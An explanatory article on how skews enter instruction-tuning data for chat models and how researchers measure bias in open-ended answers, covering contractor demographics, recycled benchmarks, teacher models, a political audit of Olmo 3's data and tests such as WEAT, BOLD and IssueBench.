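# Bias in instruction-tuning data and its effect on open-ended tasks

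## What is instruction-tuning data, and when is it biased?

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models that developers build in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, gives advice, writes stories and solves problems on request. They usually begin with instruction-tuning data ("instruction data" for short), a collection of requests, each paired with a good response. Instruction data is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but the model learns from it how to respond to requests, so a skew in it could affect a great many answers. Researchers have found plenty of bias in chat models' answers, but it is harder to establish how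 much of it comes from the instruction data, partly because most companies keep that data private.

### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text. If a user types "What should I cook for my family tonight?", the model may answer, or it may add five more questions, since web pages often list questions one after another. Instruction data supplies examples of the continuation the developer wants. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for choosing instruction data, divides each example into an instruction, an input that may be empty, and a response. For example, the instruction "Suggest a main course for a family dinner" needs no input, and the response might be "Roast chicken with potatoes and green beans". An instruction to translate a sentence would need that sentence as input. People write some of these examples by hand,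 while templates and other language models produce many of the rest.

Software then wraps each pair in a template that marks where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins, and cuts the whole into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the response become more probable. For a single pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is the loss:

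$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=t}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}; \theta)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the pair, the response starts at token t, and θ is the model's parameters. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, given the instruction and the earlier response tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum excludes the instruction tokens, which serve only as context. Training lowers the total over all the pairs in the dataset.

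The formula doesn't account for fairness or for how many other responses would have been just as good. Suppose that 1,000 pairs contain the same request for a family dinner, that 900 of the responses name a roast and 100 a curry, and that the choice comes down to one token. A model that gave the two dishes even odds would have an average loss of 0.69 on that token. Matching the 90-to-10 split would reduce the loss to 0.33, the lowest possible value. SFT therefore pulls a model toward the proportions in its data, whatever they are. Real training matches the proportions less closely, because the same request seldom recurs word for word, developers make only a few passes over the data, and the base model already assigns some responses higher probability than others.

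Most developers add further training steps. Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two responses is better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which each prompt comes with one preferred and one dispreferred response. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't need a pre-written response. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. A finished chat model may have gone through all of these steps, so bias in its answers does not necessarily come from the instruction data.

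### Closed and open-ended tasks

A closed task has an answer that someone can check as right or wrong. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a program that sorts a list either passes its tests or fails them. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no single correct one, though some answers can still be poor. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical open-ended task, in which the user names a favourite singer or film director and asks for 20 song or film titles.

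Many real requests combine parts that have a right answer with parts that are open-ended. A program may have to pass certain tests, but its comments, its software library and the invented customers in its sample data can vary. In grading, the last line of a pupil's calculation is right or wrong, but partial credit and the wording of the feedback call for judgment, which the pupil's background could influence. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper on AI in education, examines whether language models assess student work differently when it contains cues to social and economic status.

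The subject of a request therefore does not determine whether the task is open or closed. "Which year did the war end?" is closed and "Was the peace settlement fair?" is open, though both are about history.

### Kinds of bias

Bias here means that a model's outputs systematically favor a group, viewpoint, culture or product when the request does not justify it. A single odd answer does not count as bias.

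Social stereotypes are the most familiar kind of bias. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as a model's assumption that a person has some characteristic because of the group the person belongs to. Doan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models in Three Hours*, give an example from letters of recommendation that ChatGPT wrote for two fictitious people. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". Neither phrase is an insult, so a reader would notice the stereotype only by comparing the letters, and would need many such pairs to show that the difference follows the names. Even then, the reader could not tell which stage of training was responsible, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's instruction data.

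Political slant means that answers on contested public questions repeatedly favor one side, either in the position they take or in the arguments they leave out. People often notice national and cultural tilt less when it suits them. For example, a user who mentions no country asks about tenants' rights and gets American law, or asks for a wedding scene and gets a white dress and a church. The two can overlap, since a position that is moderate in one country may be partisan in another.

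Human-like errors of judgment are a kind of bias that need not involve any social group. People tend to view an operation more favorably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die, and a model has the same bias if its medical advice shifts with that change of wording. This kind of bias is easily confused with social bias. Qin and colleagues argue that fairness needs special attention because instruction-tuned models tend to show more bias than pretrained ones, but the work they cite, by Itzhak and colleagues, is about "emergent cognitive bias". Even if instruction tuning makes a model reason worse about choices, that doesn't show that it makes the model more sexist.

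The last kind is sameness of output. A user who asks for a hundred short stories may get a hundred competent ones in which most of the heroines share a first name and most of the plots end in reconciliation. Researchers call the opposite output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request many times. Sameness can also make other biases stronger. In the dinner example, a model that had learned the 90-to-10 split and always returned its most probable answer would recommend the roast every time and never the curry.

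### Biased data and biased answers

The dinner example also shows why a biased dataset can be hard to spot. Qin and colleagues describe a high-quality response as correct, coherent and pertinent to the instruction. Each of the 900 responses that suggest a roast meets these criteria. The bias is only apparent across the whole dataset, so a filter that scores one pair at a time cannot detect it. A filter for variety might, but only if its designer thought cuisine should vary. According to the same survey, most methods for selecting instruction data do not account for bias or fairness.

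A skewed dataset may not produce skewed answers, because the skew may be too slight to move the base model or a later stage of training may undo it. Even perfectly balanced instruction data can leave in place a stereotype that the model picked up in pretraining. In their outline of the field, Doan and colleagues trace bias to three sources: the training data, the labels that people attach to it, and the embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents words). They treat the measurement of bias in outputs as a separate topic. Auditing a dataset and testing a chat model can show that the data and the answers are biased, but not that one caused the other. To show that, researchers have to change the data, hold everything else fixed and see whether the answers change.

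People can also mistake unbiased behavior for bias. A model that tells every user that the Earth is billions of years old is taking a stance that the evidence justifies. A model that always declines to write threatening letters follows a policy that its developer can state and defend. A difference between two answers shows bias only if the requests don't justify it. A vegetarian, for example, should get a different menu. The conference paper *From Prompts to Policy* argues that even identical treatment can be unfair in schools, where a prompt that works well for native English speakers may put bilingual pupils at a disadvantage.

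Whether music recommendations count as biased depends on the standard. Zhang and colleagues compare the list a model gives a user who discloses nothing personal with the lists it gives users who mention, say, their religion or country. They count the model as unfair if some groups' lists are much closer to this default than others' are. By this standard, the lists can differ, but the default should fit all groups about equally well. Someone who thinks musical taste varies by country might accept an uneven default as a reasonable guess about an unknown user, and so not call the same results unfair. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey of the competing definitions, reports a lack of clear agreement on which one to apply in which context. Bias is even harder to judge on contested political questions, because someone could call the response slanted whether the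 model takes a side, lists both sides or declines to answer.

### Does the kind of task matter?

In their survey's section on future research, Qin and colleagues write that data bias "might not be that severe" for programming and maths problems. But they say that in general question answering, recommendation and creative writing, even ChatGPT could produce biased answers of a kind that would be intolerable in a domain like education.

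Qin and colleagues give no measurements for this claim, though it seems plausible, since a sum has one right answer however biased the training data is. Their survey excludes methods for making models fairer, partly because studies of data selection do not evaluate fairness.

The works they cite do little to support the comparison. Doan and colleagues wrote the outline of a half-day tutorial, which contains no experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on music and films only. *Prompting Fairness* (Chisca, Rad and Lemnaru, 2024) presents a way to reduce gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa, older models that encode text for other software and do not hold conversations. None of these three compares closed tasks with open-ended ones. The title of the fourth work, *Fairness of large language models in education* (Gao, Ni and Hu), matches the example of education but does not mention a comparison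 with maths or programming.

Two of the four works also attribute social bias in language models to data used earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues point to the large pretraining corpus, and Chisca and colleagues point to the data for self-supervised training, which is the text a model learns to predict before anyone teaches it a task. Neither work offers evidence about instruction data.

The claim is also somewhat ambiguous, because its first half is about bias in data and its second half is about bias in answers. It could be true for several reasons. Maths and programming datasets might contain less bias. They might contain as much but have less effect on a model's answers. Or they might affect answers just as much without anyone noticing, because a maths test checks only the final number, not who does the shopping and who does the engineering in the word problems. "Question answering"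 is also too broad a category to count as entirely open-ended, since it includes both factual questions, such as the capital of Peru, and matters of opinion, such as the merits of a wealth tax.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to fine-tune the same base model separately on two sets of instruction data that differ only in a known skew, then test both models on closed and open-ended tasks.

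## How do skews get into instruction data?

Instruction data can pick up skews from the people who write it, the older datasets that developers recycle, the users whose conversations they collect, and the language models that now write many of the responses. Developers then filter and mix the data, which changes the proportions again. Most of the evidence on these steps describes only the data, so each skew is a plausible but unproven cause of biased answers.

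### Hired writers and volunteers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write responses for a fine-tuning set of some 13,000 prompts and to rank model outputs. Of those who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 89% had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. These percentages are based on very few people. A satisfaction survey sent at the same time drew 19 replies, so one person may account for about five percentage points.

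Other projects hired people from different backgrounds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the 21 labellers who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American. The appendix to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that DeepMind's raters for the chatbot Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were White. Both groups judged model outputs, so their work is closer to preference data than to instruction data, but in both kinds of data the skew depends on where a company recruits.

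The skew also depends on what the company tells its recruits to do. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. The researchers then wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. A young graduate in Manila who follows such instructions closely may write much the same response as one in Ohio. The instructions may also have taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed many factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", but they did not test it.

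OpenAI's terms barred companies from using ChatGPT's output to train competing models, so Databricks, a data software company, ran a contest in which its employees wrote 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses for a model called Dolly 2.0. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described a workforce of close to 5,000 people in 40 countries, mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Search Engine Journal reported that, according to the dataset's documentation, employees had drawn on Wikipedia for some examples and so might have carried over its biases.

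Volunteers are not obviously more representative. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public effort to write and rate chatbot conversations in 35 languages. Among 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Ziems and colleagues put the number of volunteers at over 13,000, so the survey covered about 2% of them. The organizers had announced it on the chat service Discord, where the most active volunteers were most likely to see it. A small number of heavy contributors also wrote a large share of the messages, so even a balanced group of volunteers might have produced skewed data. Chance also affected the mix of languages. Spanish ranked alongside English because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community had publicized the project.

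Deliberately recruiting diverse contributors helps up to a point. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's feedback on chatbot responses, recruited participants from diverse backgrounds, but its sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and included only English speakers. A survey of contributors cannot show whether a more balanced group of writers would have produced a less biased model.

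### Benchmarks rewritten as instructions

Developers can make instruction data without hiring writers by reusing tests that researchers built for older language software. Google's Flan collection does this with templates. One such test, DROP, includes a passage about the age distribution in a city, the question "Which age group had the second most people?" and the answer "25 to 44". A template turns this item into an instruction pair by adding an instruction to answer from the passage. The same template can convert thousands of items.

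Instruction data recycled from benchmarks reflects what earlier researchers found convenient to test. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, which favors tasks with one right answer, but users of chat models often want something else. OpenAI's contractors sorted a sample of customers' prompts for InstructGPT by type, and 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Another 11.2% asked for brainstorming, while only 3.5% asked for classification and 2.6% for closed question answering. A model tuned only on recycled benchmarks would therefore get few examples of the requests that leave the most room for a viewpoint, and would have to rely on patterns learned in pretraining.

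Recycling material also preserves its original setting. Ziems and colleagues report that over half of the organizations that develop instruction datasets are in the United States or China, and that developers sometimes translate existing instructions into other languages. Translation doesn't necessarily adapt the content to another culture; a question about American school districts, for example, is still about American school districts when translated into Javanese.

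### Conversations with users

Prompts from real users are less artificial than benchmarks, but their skew depends on who the users are. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts mainly from customers trying its models on a web page. For most of the project, these customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, and OpenAI conceded that this biased the group toward "our own networks". More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

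Public collections have their own selection effects. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post, so it presumably favors exchanges they found impressive or funny. WildChat records a broader range of conversations between users and chatbots, but a few enthusiasts can still dominate parts of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with public training data, reports an example. The models' developers assembled 57,819 general chat prompts, partly from WildChat, for reinforcement learning. The most frequent characters were Natsuki (1,284 appearances), Monika (1,243), Sayori (1,076) and Yuri (957), all schoolgirls in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The developers then limited each character to ten instances. If they had not counted the characters, fan fiction about one game would have made up a noticeable part of the model's practice in open-ended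 conversation.

Olmo 3's developers also kept only English conversations from WildChat for this stage. That is reasonable for a model meant mainly for English speakers, but it discards much of what users worldwide could have added.

### Responses written by a model

In a shared conversation, the user writes the prompt and a chatbot writes the response. In other datasets, a model writes both. In Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, a language model starts with a small set of tasks written by people, generates similar tasks, and then writes the responses. Researchers at Stanford used a version of this method to make the training data for Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

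The model that writes the responses, called the teacher, can pass on its own skews. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* warned in 2023 that a model trained on ChatGPT's output would reproduce its biases. The article offered no measurements, but it reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on large datasets written by people. The preferences of OpenAI's contractors and guideline writers could therefore have reached Alpaca through GPT-3.5's responses. Someone who examined only Alpaca's 52,000 examples could not trace those preferences to their source.

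Olmo 3's instruction data combines the two sources. Its developers took prompts from WildChat and replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with ones by GPT-4.1. The topics still come from users, but any opinions, caveats and phrasing in those responses come from a single model. Relying on few teacher models may also make outputs more alike.

Developers can steer a teacher with written principles, but someone has to choose them. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes its own responses against a list of principles and rewrites them. Ziems and colleagues trace the original 2022 list to documents such as the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Google's AI principles. They argue that the individualist, rights-based reasoning in these documents may not represent other ethical traditions.

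### Filtering and mixing

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. Qin and colleagues describe one simple method in which developers score each instruction-response pair separately and keep the highest-scoring pairs until they reach a set number, without considering the makeup of the resulting subset. Suppose that half the responses in a dataset are in American English and half in Indian English, and that the scorer rates the American half higher by half a standard deviation on average. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the best-scoring tenth of the data will be about 71% American. This skew can arise even if nobody removes Indian English on purpose and every response kept is good.

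There is evidence that scorers have such preferences, although most of it concerns pretraining data. Ziems and colleagues cite work showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas, and that toxic-language classifiers have racial and linguistic biases. For instruction data, developers often use a language model or a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) as the scorer. Qin and colleagues suggest that such scorers could help remove hateful responses, because their makers have already aligned them with human preferences. That seems right for plainly hateful responses, but this alignment is a drawback for subtler skews, since the scorer may reproduce the preferences of the labellers who trained it.

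Some filters may also disadvantage tasks because they are open-ended. For part of its reinforcement-learning data, the Olmo 3 team had a smaller model answer each prompt eight times and measured how much the wording overlapped with a reference answer. To remove noisy and unsuitably difficult prompts, they dropped those with an average overlap below 0.1 or above 0.8. But good stories written from the same prompt may share little wording, so a low score could mean either that the prompt was bad or that it allowed many answers.

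Removing duplicates can shift a skew in either direction. If the 900 roasts in the earlier dinner example come in 90 wordings and the 100 curries in five, keeping one copy of each wording leaves 90 roasts and five curries, which raises the roasts' share from 90% to about 95%. If the roasts came in five wordings and the curries in 90, the curries would make up about 95% instead. Limits on individual contributors are easier to defend. OpenAI accepted no more than 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT, which at least prevented one customer from dominating the data.

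Developers then decide how much of each source to use, usually by training trial models and comparing their benchmark scores. They seldom consider fairness. For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's developers gave slightly more weight to mathematics and instruction following because training on them seemed most effective in trial runs. They also found that Flan and other collections contained complete validation or test sets from the benchmarks, which inflated some scores, though not all. A source that contains benchmark data can therefore get a larger share of the mix than it should.

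### An audit of political content

With so many steps, a developer's description of a dataset is a poor guide to its final balance, so it is better to look at the data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the political balance of the data behind three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only Olmo 3 had usable instruction data.

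The researchers drew uniform random samples of up to 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining set and up to 200,000 from most of the other sets, and processed all of Olmo 3's preference data. They left out code and mathematics subsets, then removed non-English documents. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included both non-political and centrist documents. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

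| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3, instruction data | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
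| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3, preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Olmo 3's instruction data has less political content than its main pretraining data, Dolma 3, but that content leans further left. Left-leaning documents are 1.7 times rarer than in Dolma 3, and right-leaning ones are six times rarer. The instruction data for the previous generation, Olmo 2, shows the same pattern more strongly, with 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones in the sample, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1.

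The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning than right-leaning text in two tests, so Ceron and colleagues think they may have underestimated the share of left-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its left labels were correct 83% of the time and its right labels 80%. On 145 left- or right-leaning documents from pretraining data, it found 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

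That argument doesn't account for false positives. About 39% of the news articles in the test were neutral, compared with more than 97% of the documents in the instruction data. If the classifier wrongly labelled one neutral document in 100 as left-leaning, about 1,400 of the 3,289 documents it labelled left-leaning in that sample would actually be neutral. Neither test set contained instruction data, so its actual error rate on such data is unknown.

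The most common topics among politically labelled documents in the instruction data, though not in Dolma 3, include some with keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". Many of these documents may be examples that teach the model to decline requests to demean a group. The classifier's instructions list social justice among progressive policies, so it could well count such refusals as left-leaning, though some readers would consider them ordinary good manners. The ratio of 6.28 is good evidence of an imbalance under this definition of left and right, which follows American party lines, but it doesn't mean that the dataset contains six times as much campaigning for one party.

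Ceron and colleagues also checked their results against the news outlets that documents came from. Of the pretraining documents from outlets they could classify, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were left-leaning, so the check adds little. They could not apply the check to the instruction data, which lacks web addresses.

### From slanted data to slanted answers

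The same researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions. They took 239 statements from European voting guides, on eight policy issues such as migration, welfare and the environment, and put each statement to each model 2,160 times in varied wordings. They scored each model on each issue from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favor). To score the data, they had another language model judge whether each document supported or opposed a policy, then subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total of the two.

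Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. It was 0.96 between Olmo 3's instruction data and the model fine-tuned on it. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

These correlations are high, but each is based on eight points, one per policy issue. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. The datasets also resemble one another, which is a more serious problem. RefinedWeb, which Falcon 2 was trained on, has a correlation of 0.96 with Dolma 3, which it was not trained on. Correlations of 0.88 and 0.96 imply a correlation of at least 0.70 between Falcon 2's opinions and Dolma 3. A model can evidently match data it was not trained on, so a match does not identify the source of its opinions. Ceron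 and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that changing the data would change the model.

Olmo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3 before any supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining had an influence. However, the correlation may not reflect ordinary pretraining data alone, because Olmo 3's developers had mixed some instruction data into late pretraining after finding that it raised benchmark scores. For political slant, the audit shows a skew in the instruction data and a matching pattern in the answers, but it cannot separate the effect of the instruction data from other causes.

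### What outsiders cannot check

The audit was possible only because Olmo 3's data is public, and it covered only part of that data. Ceron and colleagues did not count how often the examples cast women as nurses or set a wedding in a church. They also skipped the reinforcement-learning data, saying it was mainly mathematics and code, although general chat accounts for about 29% of the prompts in the Olmo 3 team's breakdown for its instruct model.

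Outsiders can't count what is in a private instruction dataset. They can test the model's answers for slant, but they don't know who wrote the examples, which teacher models the developer used, or what the developer filtered out. OpenAI's old survey of InstructGPT contractors doesn't show who writes examples for its current models. A private dataset might be more or less skewed than Olmo 3's, and its developer may have balanced it carefully.

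## How is bias in open-ended answers measured?

Researchers measure bias in open-ended answers by collecting many answers and comparing them. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose and how they score the answers.

### The paired-prompt test

In a paired-prompt test, a researcher writes a request, changes one detail, and sends both versions to the model many times. Suppose the researcher asks for career advice for a friend who is good with people and wants a steady job. When the friend is called Maria, the model suggests nursing in 150 of 500 answers, or 30%. When the friend is called Mark, it suggests nursing in 90 of 500, or 18%, a gap of 12 percentage points.

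Chat models choose their words partly at random, so some gap would usually appear even if the model treated the two names alike. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying gaps that fit the data reasonably well:

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions (0.30 and 0.18), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The square root comes to 0.027, so the interval is 12 points plus or minus 5.2, or about 7 to 17. Chance alone would not easily explain that gap. With the same percentages but only 50 answers per name, the interval would run from about −5 to 29, which includes zero.

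The interval covers only the randomness in answers to this one request. A different wording might produce a gap of 3 points or 20, which the researcher couldn't learn by collecting another thousand answers to the original wording. Names also suggest more than gender. For example, the model may be responding to Maria as a Hispanic name. To attribute the gap to gender, the researcher needs many names and many wordings, and has to account for the fact that answers about the same name are not independent.

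Paired prompts also can't detect sameness of output, which shows only when researchers compare answers to the same request.

### Associations and probabilities

Some older tests examine a model's internals instead of its answers. They draw on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words or faces using two keys. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a version in which White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant words, before the pairings switch. People tend to respond faster to the first arrangement, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of implicit bias. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this bias as automatic, unconscious, and possibly at odds with what people report about themselves.

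The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), introduced in 2017, replaces speed with similarity between embeddings. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, such as career words A and family words B, it computes:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. A positive score means the word lies closer to the career words. Researchers average the scores for men's names and for women's names, then subtract one average from the other. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they randomly reassign the names to the two groups many times and see how often this produces a difference as large. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) does the same with short, bland sentences such as "This is Maria".

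Both tests measure how a model represents language, which may not affect what it writes. A model could associate nurses with women, which helps it follow a novel set in 1950, and still give users named Maria and Mark the same advice. Outsiders also can't run these tests on a commercial chat model whose embeddings are private.

Bai and colleagues turned the idea into a prompt, the Word Association Test, which gives a chat model a list of words and has it label each with one of two targets, such as "Ben" or "Julia". According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the score is the sum of two proportions, minus 1. If a model gives Ben seven of eight career words and Julia six of eight family words, it scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625. A score of 0 means no overall bias in either direction, and 1 means a perfect match with the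 stereotype. Models that showed little bias on more explicit tests still had systematic biases on this one. But the test forces a choice, and a model that has to give "salary" to either Ben or Julia might never connect the word with either name in ordinary use.

Probability tests compare sentences instead of words. CrowS-Pairs (Nangia et al., 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Researchers count how often a model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, which a model with no preference would do about half the time. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services may not provide. It also covers only sentences that somebody else wrote, and a model can assign the higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence while being very unlikely to write either.

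### Scoring generated text

BOLD is closer to ordinary use because the model writes the text. It consists of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and covers 43 groups defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. The model continues each opening, and software scores the result for sentiment, toxicity, emotion, references to men or women, and "regard", which is the attitude toward the group rather than the general mood.

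Dhamala and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the group named in the prompt. They used only actors in their gender prompts, so that differences between professions wouldn't look like differences between men and women. They also replaced names with neutral words before scoring, to keep bias in the classifiers from affecting the results. Most of the models they tested showed more social bias than the Wikipedia text did. Those models included GPT-2 and BERT, which had no instruction tuning, so instruction data cannot have caused the result.

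Classifiers and word counts miss much of what a reader would notice. The recommendation letters that call Kelly "warm" and Joseph a "natural leader" would both get a high sentiment score. One of BOLD's measures labels a text male if it contains more male words than female ones. That rule would label "The nurse told him that he could go home" male, although the sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender.

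The scores can also change with settings that have nothing to do with bias. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue BOLD's prompts and divided the average score for women by the average for men. For toxicity, the ratio was 1.07 when the model added ten tokens and 1.43 when it added fifty. For sentiment, one popular tool gave 1.03, slightly favorable to women, and another gave 0.94. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, could reverse the toxicity gap. For GPT-3, one toxicity classifier gave a ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85 with the same prompts and settings.

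Some of this instability comes from the ratios. Toxic text is rare, so both averages can be tiny, and 0.002 divided by 0.001 gives the same ratio as 0.4 divided by 0.2. The toxicity ratio between continuations about Sikhism and Hinduism was 18 at ten tokens and 3.8 at forty. Reporting the difference in points, as in the Maria and Mark example, would make such results less dramatic, but it wouldn't help when two classifiers give differences in opposite directions.

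Some of the text the classifier flagged as toxic wasn't derogatory toward the group. One continuation described a crime against a bride, and the classifier counted it toward the toxicity of text about women. Akyürek and colleagues recommended that researchers publish results for several prompt sets, settings and metrics side by side, and have people check a sample.

### IssueBench

Many studies of political slant gave models multiple-choice questionnaires, even though few users question models this way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models often take a different stance when they write freely than when they pick from fixed options. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2025) tests models with requests that users commonly make, for an essay, a blog post or a poem.

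The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations, including ShareGPT, WildChat and PRISM. Keyword and language filters reduced these to 408,100, and GPT-4 identified 32,100 of them as political. They grouped similar prompts and extracted 212 issues, from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars. They wrote each issue in three framings: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad").

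Separately, four graduate students took the prompts that requested help with writing and removed the topic and any slant, leaving everything else alone, including the spelling. This produced 3,916 different templates, such as "write me a poeem about" followed by a gap for the issue. Combining them with 212 issues and three framings gives 2,490,576 prompts.

The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, which produced 636,000 prompts, and collected five answers to each prompt from eight chat models. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each answer as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. The researchers counted a model as having a stance on an issue if at least half of its answers got the same label. The table shows the number of issues, out of 212, on which each model had a stance. The first four columns are for neutral framings. The last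 two show how often each model took the requested side when the framing was positive or negative.

| Model | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Any stance | Positive on request | Negative on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 55 | 43 | 156 | 128 | 167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 160 | 139 | 163 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 | 68 | 33 | 159 | 122 | 128 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60 | 71 | 31 | 162 | 133 | 147 |
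| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 171 | 138 | 152 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 66 | 65 | 39 | 170 | 127 | 123 |
| Olmo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 171 | 135 | 132 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 180 | 167 | 197 |

(Llama 3.1 8B's total includes one issue on which it mostly refused.)

Every model had a stance on more than 70% of the issues, and GPT-4o mini was consistently one-sided on 111 of them. The table probably understates this. If 40% of a model's answers on an issue were only positive and another 40% were mostly positive, the issue would not count because neither label would reach half.

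Some of these stances are unobjectionable, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. GPT-4o mini stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favored gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, two issues on which Americans disagree. The models usually took a side when the prompt specified one, though they often added a point for the other side. GPT-4o mini wrote a wholly negative text on request less often when its default stance on the issue was more positive.

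The eight models had very similar patterns of stances. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), no pair differed by more than 0.02 on average. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Qwen 2.5 72B, developed in China, often wrote favorably about the country's political system, while the other models were more negative.

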